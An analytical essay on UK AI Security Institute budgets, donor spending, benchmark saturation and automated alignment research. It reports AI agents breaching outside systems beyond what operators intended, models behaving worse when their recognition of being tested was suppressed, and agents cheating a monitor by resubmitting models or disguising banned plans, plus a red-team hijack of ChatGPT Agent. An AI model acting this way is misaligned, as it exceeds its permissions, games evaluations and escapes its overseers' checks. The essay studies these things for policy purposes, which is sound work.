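AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which allocated it £66 million for the year from April 2025 (DSIT, 2025). Two months later the government published its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets several years ahead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI got £240 million of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand AI in Britain. A table DSIT (2025) published in October split the £240 million into £60 million a year until 2029/30.

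The ministers' commitment to fund AISI is the best British example of counter-cyclical spending on AI safety, because they made it during the quiet period, a year before the incidents. It gave the institute a budget that did not depend on the news in any one year, so it could offer staff longer contracts and plan research that takes several years.

However, the plan held AISI's budget slightly below its existing level. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the October table, only AISI and Britain's contribution to EU programmes get less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16% less than AISI had that year. Over the same period, the department's total research budget grows faster than inflation, and the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science,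 rises from £184 million to £400 million.

According to a footnote to the table, the money was to "maintain current operations". That would be enough if the work stayed the same size, but the price of running the newest AI models has been at least tripling each year. Suppose AISI spends a tenth of its £60 million on running those models and the cost triples each year. That bill would rise from £6 million to £18 million in the second year and £54 million in the third, leaving £6 million for everything else. AISI could avoid this by running fewer tests or getting free access from developers, but a budget that is flat in pounds can still reduce how much it can test.

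The plan is also weaker evidence of ministers' attitude to AI risk than it seems. AISI got a multi-year settlement because the Treasury set multi-year budgets for every department at the same time. An accounting rule may explain the plan's length. DSIT's budget memorandum for 2026/27 counts research as capital spending (DSIT, 2026), and the Spending Review set capital budgets to 2029/30 but day-to-day budgets only to 2028/29. If DSIT had classed AISI's work as day-to-day spending, the plan would probably have ended a year earlier.

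Still, keeping AISI's funding was a deliberate decision. The UK government described its 2025 spending review as the first zero-based review in nearly 18 years, meaning departments had to justify their spending from scratch instead of starting from last year's figure. AISI was a two-year-old experiment and had no large disaster to cite in its defence, so it could easily have lost more than 9% of its budget.

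The commitment isn't binding. DSIT calls its figures a guide and plans to move money away from programmes that don't deliver what it expects. This is reasonable, and the case for waiting depends on it, since a government that finds the danger to be small should be able to stop paying. But a new minister who is less interested in AI risk can also cut the budget without a separate vote in Parliament. Bank regulators have a similar freedom to lower the capital buffer, but they have to publish the indicator they are supposed to use. DSIT could likewise say in advance what evidence would lead it to raise or cut AISI's budget.

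### What the October 2026 Budget added

The extra £120 million raises AISI's planned total for the four years from £240 million to £360 million, if it all falls within that period. HM Treasury announced the sum on 24 October without saying which years it covers, although HM Treasury did specify "the next three years" for a smaller increase at another new body, the AI Economics Institute. The effect on AISI depends a great deal on the answer:

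| If the £120m covers | Extra a year | AISI's yearly budget | Rise over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60m | £120m | 100% |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40m | £100m | 67% |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30m | £90m | 50% |

Three years seems the most natural reading, because the increase would then end with the existing plan. Under the two-year reading, AISI would double in size and then have to halve in 2029/30, which is the kind of sudden stop that did the most harm at the NIH. A ministry can avoid this by publishing a funding figure for the year after the increase ends.

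The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. According to Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, the unit will detect and respond to agents that operate outside their intended controls. Professional Security's *Budget comments* adds that it will investigate incidents. This funding is the most directly related to the events of the summer. The unit's work differs from AISI's testing because it begins only after developers' own controls have failed.

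*Budget Bytes*, by the industry association techUK, puts the Budget's AI security spending at more than £415 million. That figure includes £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for AISI, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £60 million for a National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents to defend computer networks. The agentic unit and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and councils bring the total to £479 million.

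Only a quarter of that goes to AISI. Much of the rest pays for societal resilience, and some of it would be useful even if AI made no further progress, because criminals already break into hospital computers. A government can easily justify such spending when nobody knows how dangerous future AI systems will be. The headline figure of £700 million for AI also covers money for British companies and regional growth, so it is a very poor guide to how much Britain spends on finding out how dangerous those systems will be.

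### The reasons officials gave

The reasons for British spending have changed since 2025, even where the money goes to the same institute.

| Source and date | Reason given | Type |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, April 2025 | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI | Information |
| DSIT, October 2025 | Maintain current operations | Continuity |
| HM Treasury, October 2026, on AISI | Keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI, and develop technical standards | Scientific leadership |
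| HM Treasury, October 2026, on the whole security package | Protect the country, reassure investors and encourage adoption | National security, public trust and adoption |
| techUK, November 2026 | Expertise, and credibility abroad | Scientific leadership |

The reason given in April 2025 is the closest to the option-value argument. It justifies AISI by what governments will learn, and it holds whether the tests find a large danger or a small one. Someone could check it by finding out which decisions AISI's results changed.

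By October 2026 the government was justifying the spending more by the need for trust. The Budget document, as Professional Security quotes it, says that AI's opportunities "can only be realised if it is trusted and secure". Koopman reports that the Treasury cited OECD estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. Britain's GDP is about £3 trillion, so if the £120 million for AISI raised growth by 0.01 percentage points in a single year, output would be about £300 million a year higher from then on.

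Nobody has shown that testing has this effect. In polling from March 2026, cited in the same techUK article, firms of all sizes named high upfront costs among their main barriers to adopting AI. Cheaper software or a tax break might do more for adoption than a testing institute would. Distrust could be another barrier, and a serious accident could make it a much bigger one. The government could test the argument by asking firms that have decided against using AI whether an independent test result would change their minds, then seeing what they do when one becomes available.

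Scientific leadership is harder to test as a reason for spending, and a government can use it to defend almost any research. One possible measure is whether developers and other countries use AISI's methods voluntarily. Being first is an advantage only while other countries are behind, so seeking leadership is a reason to spend early even if the work is expensive and the danger is distant.

Ministers may also have wanted a strong institute to help secure access to American models. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with British testers until American testing was complete. Britain then negotiated to keep its access. A bigger budget can make AISI a more useful partner, but the episode shows that a foreign government could still leave an expensive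 team without models to test.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, came closest to an insurance argument. In a speech on 12 October, he argued that Britain must act now to prepare for serious incidents because failures could become far worse as AI systems grow more powerful (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). He considered it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like the one on Australian health data (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). He gave no date for such an attack, so no number of years without one could prove him wrong. He also did not estimate how much the planned measures would reduce the damage.

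None of these official reasons is that the work costs less when few people are worried about AI. The closest to a financial argument is DSIT's estimate that each pound spent on public research generates £8 of net benefits in the long run. That is an average for all public research, so it can't show that AISI is a better use of money than, for example, weather forecasting, or that spending this year is better than spending next year. In the United States, the complaint about testers' pay at the July hearing was about the gap between government and private salaries, which exists whether or not people are worried about AI.

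The cost claim therefore almost never appears in the official record. Advocates who want ministers to accept it would have to supply the evidence themselves, and the evidence on rapid research expansion is mixed. Most of the reasons ministers do give would apply in any year, but reasons such as trust and national security are much more persuasive after something has gone wrong.

### Whether the money followed alarm

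The order of events in 2026 fits pro-cyclical spending:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | DSIT reports that the Treasury has given it no extra money since the 2025 settlement | DSIT |
| June | An OpenAI agent hacks an Australian government website, although the public learns of it only in September | TechRadar |
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reach its main database | ITPro |
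| Summer | It emerges that four versions of Anthropic's Claude have breached other organisations' systems | ITPro |
| 22 October | Governments and companies shut down websites after AI models find serious flaws in PHP, a common programming language | The Straits Times |
| 24 October | The Treasury announces £120m for AISI | HM Treasury |
| 28 October | The Budget includes £40m for the agentic security unit | Koopman |

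The PHP flaws probably did not affect the size of the Treasury's package. They took 32 British government services offline, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*, but the Treasury announced the package only two days later, and officials normally settle such sums weeks before a Budget. The summer's incidents happened early enough to have influenced the amount.

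A comparison with the previous year supports the link between the incidents and the funding. The department's May 2026 statement also covers the autumn 2025 Budget, so that Budget, which came before the incidents, gave DSIT no extra money. The next Budget, which came after them, gave AISI £120 million. But this compares only two Budgets, and the Treasury had little reason to reopen the four-year settlement in autumn 2025, when it was a few months old. Several other things had also changed by October 2026.

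Growing AI capabilities may also explain the budget increase. In a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's May figures on how fast models were improving at cyber tasks. That improvement alone might have led a government to raise the budget, even if it had never heard of Hugging Face. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the incidents were partly a result of the new abilities.

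Raising the budget after an incident is pro-cyclical, but it is a sensible use of evidence if the incident reveals something new about the danger. The summer's events provided some new evidence. Narayan told Parliament that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, including in a case reported by AISI itself. Test scores can show that a model is able to break into a network, but not how often it will do so unasked. Pro-cyclical funding is harmful if the money comes too late to build the capacity, or if it is withdrawn while the danger remains.

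Lobbying is another possible explanation. techUK asked for more AISI funding in its Budget submission and later called the increase "a welcome win". But the submission dates from September 2026, after the first incidents, so it isn't evidence of industry pressure before the alarm. techUK also asked for financial support for small firms adopting AI and a tax credit for open-source investment, but got neither. A request from industry clearly wasn't enough by itself, although it may have helped a proposal that ministers already liked.

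The political calendar also matters. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026, and the October Budget was John Healey's first as Chancellor. New ministers often want to announce their own programmes, and the Budget was their first good opportunity to change the 2025 plans. At least one part of the package, the Cyber Shield, predates the incidents. The National Cyber Security Centre announced it in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026*, and the £60 million pays for its first phase.

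The Treasury's division of the money also suggests that panic was not the only motive. Biosecurity got the largest share, £165 million, although none of the incidents in the table involved biology. The agentic unit, whose work is most closely related to the incidents, got £40 million, or about 8% of the £479 million. If ministers had only been reacting to the news, they would probably have spent more on controlling agents and less on detecting diseases. They may have used public concern to fund things that officials had wanted for some time.

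Alarm probably affected the size and timing of the increase, and it very likely explains the agentic unit. The evidence can't show that AISI would have got nothing without it. Whitehall's records could help settle this if they show how much AISI asked for before July. If it asked for £120 million, the idea came before the incidents, though they may have helped it get the money. If it asked for £20 million, most of the increase would look like a response to the incidents.

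Spending promises were also easier to get than rules. After Narayan's October speech, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies how AI affects society, complained that he had offered no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Funding more testing may be the easiest step for a worried government, since it doesn't require confronting AI companies. It is reasonable for a ministry unsure about the danger to fund testing first, as long as the results can still lead to rules later.

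The most prominent alarm came after the Budget. In late November, a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. AISI wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks in a letter dated 29 November, which the government published (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he would chair, and plans for an international agreement on AI safety (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which could add to its workload.

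According to one commentator cited in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The same article cites the Financial Times's description of AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office. If they are right, the £120 million came before the Prime Minister was personally worried. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants steady funding, because it suggests that ministers and officials can raise a budget before the Prime Minister is alarmed. It also means that AISI's next budget decision could come at a time of much greater alarm, when it will be tempting to expand the institute faster than it can hire.

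It will be clearer whether British funding is pro-cyclical when the news improves. Before the incidents, AISI's planned budget for 2029/30 was £60 million. If ministers let the budget fall back to that figure after two quiet years, without any evidence that the danger has shrunk, the increase will look like the American health emergency grants after 2002. The comparison won't hold if the budget stays near £100 million, or if ministers cut it because tests show that the risk is lower.

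### What donors have done

Foundations don't have to wait for a Budget or win an election, so they could spend more steadily than governments. They can also fund work that a ministry would find hard to defend, such as research on dangers most voters have never heard of.

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) is one of the largest donors to AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or more if it received enough good proposals. That rate equals $96 million a year, slightly more than AISI's whole budget at the time, though the foundation didn't commit to sustaining it. The call came more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026, so it was not a response to them.

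In its review of 2024, the foundation admitted that it had spent too slowly on technical safety research and should have expanded earlier. It gave difficulty hiring senior staff as one reason. This is unusually direct support for early spending, and the foundation had no obvious interest in making itself look bad. However, the judgment was made with hindsight and concerns how much the foundation could have achieved, not what the work would have cost. It also shows that a donor with plenty of money can fail to spend it for lack of people who can choose good projects. A foundation that wants to give quickly after a warning needs to hire those people beforehand, just as a ministry needs to hire testers.

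The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI and owns a large share of it, has far more money, at least on paper. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, without saying how much would go to each or by when. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. The foundation would in effect be saving most of it, although it has not presented this as an argument for waiting.

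Its reason for funding AI resilience is a comparison with the internet, which needed a cyber security industry to protect banks, hospitals and power grids. This is closest to the insurance claim, but it doesn't clearly support acting early. Much of that industry grew up after attacks had begun, when companies could see what they were defending against, and the internet survived the delay. Anyone who uses the comparison to argue for early spending has to explain why a similar delay would do more harm with AI.

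The foundation's wealth also makes steady funding difficult. Most of it is shares in one AI company, so the foundation can give most when the AI industry is booming. A serious accident could reduce the value of the shares just when safety work became urgent. Donors in this field saw something similar when FTX collapsed in 2022. The foundation could protect itself by selling some shares while prices are high and keeping the proceeds in a reserve for safety work. It would give up some growth if the company kept doing well, but the money would be there after a crash.

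The foundation that controls OpenAI also has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's own agents caused several of the incidents of 2026, and the foundation may be reluctant to pay for research that would slow the company down. Shared funding may reduce this problem. AISI runs a grant programme called the Alignment Project, which started with £15 million in July 2025 and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Because AISI manages the programme, OpenAI does not decide alone what the research should look for. Adding the £27 million to AISI's budget could count some money twice, since part of the public share may come from that budget.

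Explicit arguments for saving, such as the one in Dickens's 2021 model, are easier to find among individual donors. His reasoning, like the foundations', depends on when the danger will come and how much good the money can do. He does not claim that researchers cost less to hire while nobody is worried.

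## How long AI safety research and tests stay useful

Early spending pays off only if what it buys is still useful when the danger arrives. In most of the mathematical models, research loses value at a steady rate. In practice, test questions can become obsolete in months, a research idea can go unused for years before anyone needs it, and a developer can suddenly withdraw access to its models.

### How quickly models outgrow tests

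The table tracks the questions in three tests of the most capable models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine learning and cyber security tasks, each rated by how long it takes a human expert.

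| Questions | Introduced | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | Best score rose from about 5% to 97.6%, after corrections to the questions | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% on a comparable set-up | 5 months |
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | METR replaced it with a suite that had more long tasks | 10 months |
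| METR's second suite | January 2026 | METR warned that it could not measure the best models reliably | 3 months |

Cook guessed that work that becomes outdated quickly loses value at a continuous rate of 50% a year, which halves its value in about 17 months. Tier 4 and both of METR's suites became outdated faster than that.

Part of the rise in Tier 4 scores came from changes to the questions. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. A month later, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had rejected correct answers, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the old set.

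GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the old set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. If faults in the set limited the maximum score to 62%, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 60% of the solvable problems. Some of the faults may have been harmless, so the true figure is probably between 38% and 60%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. That score corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

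There is no sign in the scores that FrontierMath became less useful because OpenAI had seen some of the questions. OpenAI paid for the test and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old set. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, a difference that Epoch did not consider statistically significant.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier models scored 0.26% when it launched the test, and a later revision gave the best of them 0.50%. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with software that gives every model the same simple way to keep notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own memory features, and 96.7% with that software even when its reasoning setting was "none".

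According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard software. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very fast, but it leaves the test some room to distinguish between models.

METR's test suite has too few long tasks. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Within weeks, METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its *Progress Report* (2026). In May, it added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

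Tests make the news when models beat them quickly, so these examples probably exaggerate how fast tests age. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. They took the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divided it by SE, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance:

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

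saturation = e^(−R²)

Saturation is close to 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and 0.7 or more counts as high. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88%, saturation is 0.84 on a test of 400 questions but 0.41 on a test of 10,000, because chance affects scores less on the longer test. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because their formula gives larger tests lower saturation for the same model scores.

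43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. A difference that small could be due to chance. It also doesn't show that old tests stay useful, because the study included only benchmarks with fairly recent results, and those taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them. This excluded tests that everyone had abandoned. Keeping test questions private made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

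### What is left when a test wears out

A saturated test may still be useful for checking whether a cheaper model has caught up, or whether a new version has lost an ability or a safeguard. If the test measures a dangerous ability, a high score matters because testers can no longer reassure ministers that models lack that ability. They then need harder tests to find out how far it goes, and people who can write those tests.

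Epoch had a harder test within months of correcting Tier 4. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, according to Epoch AI's announcement of the test. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a proof. This removes the risk of a wrong answer key, which a test like Tier 4 can have. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model a budget of $300 per problem, or about $20,000 for the whole test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

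The new test also shows a weakness in the saturation formula. If the other four models scored zero, the formula gives 0.78, which counts as highly saturated even though almost every problem is unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and warn against reading it as success. A ministry deciding when to replace its tests needs to check both how high the scores are and how close together they are.

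The software that runs tests stays useful longer than the test questions. METR wrote its own in 2023 and later switched to Inspect, an open-source framework from Britain's AISI. Epoch also uses Inspect, according to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Neither organisation had to build a new system when its questions stopped being useful. AISI's early work on Inspect has therefore already outlasted several sets of questions, and it also helps testers that Britain doesn't fund.

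Test methods can also become unreliable. METR measured how much AI speeds up programmers by randomly deciding whether they could use it on each task. In its follow-up study, some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer a useful measure. The method became unreliable in about a year because people had changed how they worked, and adding more tasks would not have fixed it.

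METR's staff noticed the problem and began looking for other methods, such as analysing records of programmers' sessions with AI. They are also working on how to test a model that knows it is being tested, perhaps by building realistic simulations or by checking the model's internal activity for signs that it knows. A funder who had paid only for the 2025 tests would have had no staff to do this work.

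### Early research that people still use

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do a backflip by trying to score well with that model. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT.

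Developers have since used the idea on a large scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train Llama 2-Chat. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to stop small models from seeking power, 95% of the agents' methods learned from preferences, mostly with a simpler technique from 2023. The idea has therefore stayed useful for nine years. At Cook's guess of a 3% annual decay rate, it would have kept about three quarters of its value, which fits this continued use better than the 1% it would have kept at a rate of 50%.

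This is good evidence that some safety research lasts, but weaker evidence that it had to be done early. A company that wanted a more helpful chatbot in 2022 had a strong commercial reason to try human comparisons, and the 2017 experiment was small. The experience researchers gained over the five years in between, as they extended the method from robots and video games to text, would have taken longer to replace.

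Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, has become useful less directly. Much of the early work, in the late 2010s, was on image-recognition networks, and the specific features researchers found in them are of little use for a chatbot. But Chris Olah, who led much of that work, later led Anthropic's interpretability team. In 2024, other researchers found that a language model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity. Two years later, Chen and colleagues' agents edited this direction to make models resist jailbreaks.

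Developers have also used interpretability to help decide whether a model is safe to release. For the system card released with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which an ordinary test could easily have missed. The people and the approach lasted much longer than the findings about image networks.

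Debate is an early idea that, unlike learning from preferences, has not become a standard part of training. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Irving, now at AISI, also co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which warns that existing versions of debate may not work because they have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same flaws.

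Yet Bowkis and colleagues also name scalable oversight, the family of methods that includes debate, as one of two leading candidates for supervising AI research that people can't easily check. Debate's eight years of little use may mean that it was a poor idea or that nobody has needed it yet, and a steady rate of depreciation describes neither case well.

Tracing today's methods back to their origins reveals only the research that succeeded. Suppose funders paid for 100 safety projects in 2017 and three of them shaped today's models. Tracing back from those models would turn up only the three successes, and would miss that the success rate was 3%. Three successes might still justify funding all 100 projects, but a funder can't judge that without knowing about the other 97. A fairer study would take every safety paper that a given set of organisations published or funded in one year, and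 ask current developers which results they use.

Counting citations would not solve the problem, because researchers tend to build on whatever is already popular, and AI agents do too. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, built on the same 2023 idea. A neglected result from 2017 could be just as good and never appear in a citation count.

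### Standing teams and access to models

The main argument for a permanent testing team is that it can start work as soon as a new model is ready. AISI's history gives a rough idea of how long it takes to reach that point. In April 2023 Britain announced the taskforce that became AISI, and in June 2024 Anthropic said the institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. A government that started from nothing after the incidents of July 2026 and also took 14 months would test its first unreleased model in September 2027. It could probably go faster now, since Inspect is free and it could hire testers trained elsewhere, but it would still have to negotiate access to models.

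METR's record suggests that early access to models matters at least as much as staff. METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release and added the result to its public chart on 19 November 2025, the day the model came out. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro the day before, but METR's result for it appeared 11 weeks later, on 3 February 2026. An evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, so testing time explains little of the delay. Early access may not explain all of it, because METR was changing its task suite in January and chooses which models to test first.

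Permanent teams also find flaws that developers have missed. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for its users. CAISI's testers combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI had also sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

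These examples come from a developer that chose which findings to publish. They also don't show that a permanent government team was necessary, since a security company hired for a month might have found the same flaws. An established team has a clearer advantage in comparing models over time. For example, AISI could compare the effort needed to jailbreak two models only because its staff had attacked both.

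There is also evidence against relying on permanent teams. METR said it had limited capacity, and in May 2026 it still had no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Epoch's experts had vetted the FrontierMath problems, but 42% turned out to contain errors. OpenAI, not ARC Prize, explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on ARC-AGI-3, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official software lacked two features the model normally uses. Developers know their own models best, so an outside team without their help can underestimate what a model can do.

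Staff are useful to a team only while they stay. If a quarter of a team leaves each year, 42% of its original members remain after three years. The team can still keep its skills if newcomers learn from those who remain, which is a reason not to let it shrink to a few people in quiet years. Early access to new models is easier to lose, as Britain found when President Trump asked American developers to hold back their newest models. Funders should therefore be slow to treat that access as an asset they own.

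### The case for leaving research to AI

A funder might accept all this and still prefer to save the money, because AI systems may soon do safety research cheaply. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more promising ideas than people to work on them, which makes automation attractive. Their AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* presented the work as a test of whether AI can help align itself.

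The August study by Chen and colleagues covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. For each one, AI agents first wrote a survey of earlier research. Five more agents, all based on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and sharing their results. Training a small open model with each method was limited to about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.

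The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five safety tests at once. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that resisted 60% of jailbreaks before training and 80% afterwards has closed half the gap to resisting them all. The overall score was the geometric mean across tests, so closing 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another counted as 40%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions were also rejected.

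For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced bad behaviour in almost all of the longer simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as a final check.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The best automated method did better than these ideas on all seven behaviours they covered. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours.

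But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning attempt was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct. A fairer one would let the researchers revise their ideas too, or compare their ideas with the agents' first attempts.

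The costs are more persuasive. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The agents also needed about 75 hours of training time on the chip, and neither figure includes the cost of building the tests.

Diminishing returns remove much of the benefit of waiting for labour to become cheaper, even if its cost falls 37-fold. Suppose this fall applies to the last two years of the earlier worked example with 3% depreciation. With an exponent of 0.3, the same money buys only about three times as much research in those years. Plan A, which spends steadily, ends with 12.5 units, and plan B, which waits, ends with 9.3. Costs would have to fall about 300-fold for plan B to end with more. This result depends on a guess about how quickly returns diminish,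 and agents that work well in parallel could make waiting more attractive than the example suggests.

Chen and colleagues also tried the method on a model close to the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised that version's safety score to 65% in about 60 hours. The version Anthropic released, after full safety training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples, but the early version had already had some safety training. The 65% score also comes from the same kind of simulated conversations that Sonnet 5 was working to improve. The result may not extend to behaviours outside the ten.

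Anthropic's blog presented the study under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which is more accurate because the agents worked on problems for which people already had good tests.

### Checking automated research

This reliance on existing tests is the main weakness in the case for waiting. Chen and colleagues found that when agents trained on a single test, they did not produce a method that worked more widely. Each of the ten behaviours had three to five tests plus a hidden one, so somebody first had to build and validate between 40 and 60 tests. If nobody had learned to measure a failure, the agents had no test to work towards.

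The agents may also have relied on earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of past work in one experiment on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each version only once, so the drop could be due to chance. It could also understate how much the agents relied on earlier research, because their underlying model had presumably been trained on much of it. Human guidance did not seem to help. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own, which supports the view that people should use their time for tests rather than for suggesting methods.

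A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating by agents among 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but some had copied the format of a test or disguised a banned plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgement on each case and was also the model behind the agents. It may have missed cheating that it could not recognise, so the true number may be higher.

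Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about honest mistakes. They expect automated research to end in a judgement about whether the next AI system is safe, and there is no known correct answer to check that judgement against. Researchers can't deploy a dangerous model to see whether it does harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and decide how much it proves.

Combining the evidence is difficult even if each piece is sound. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. All three miss it in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if they share the same blind spot. Wrongly assuming independence would then understate the chance that all three miss it 25-fold. AI agents with the same training are especially likely to share blind spots.

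Training on human approval makes this worse, because it teaches a model to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Models also make mistakes that people are unlikely to make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested what the test is for. Errors can build up if each generation of AI checks the next. If each step has a 5% chance of a serious undetected error, the chance of at least one in ten steps is about 40%.

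Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also make hard-to-spot errors, and give the example of 19th-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible ether until better experiments eventually corrected them. With a powerful AI system, the correction might come only after a disaster. Bowkis and colleagues describe what could go wrong but don't measure how often AI reviewers miss errors that people would catch. They also work for AISI, which funds research on this problem.

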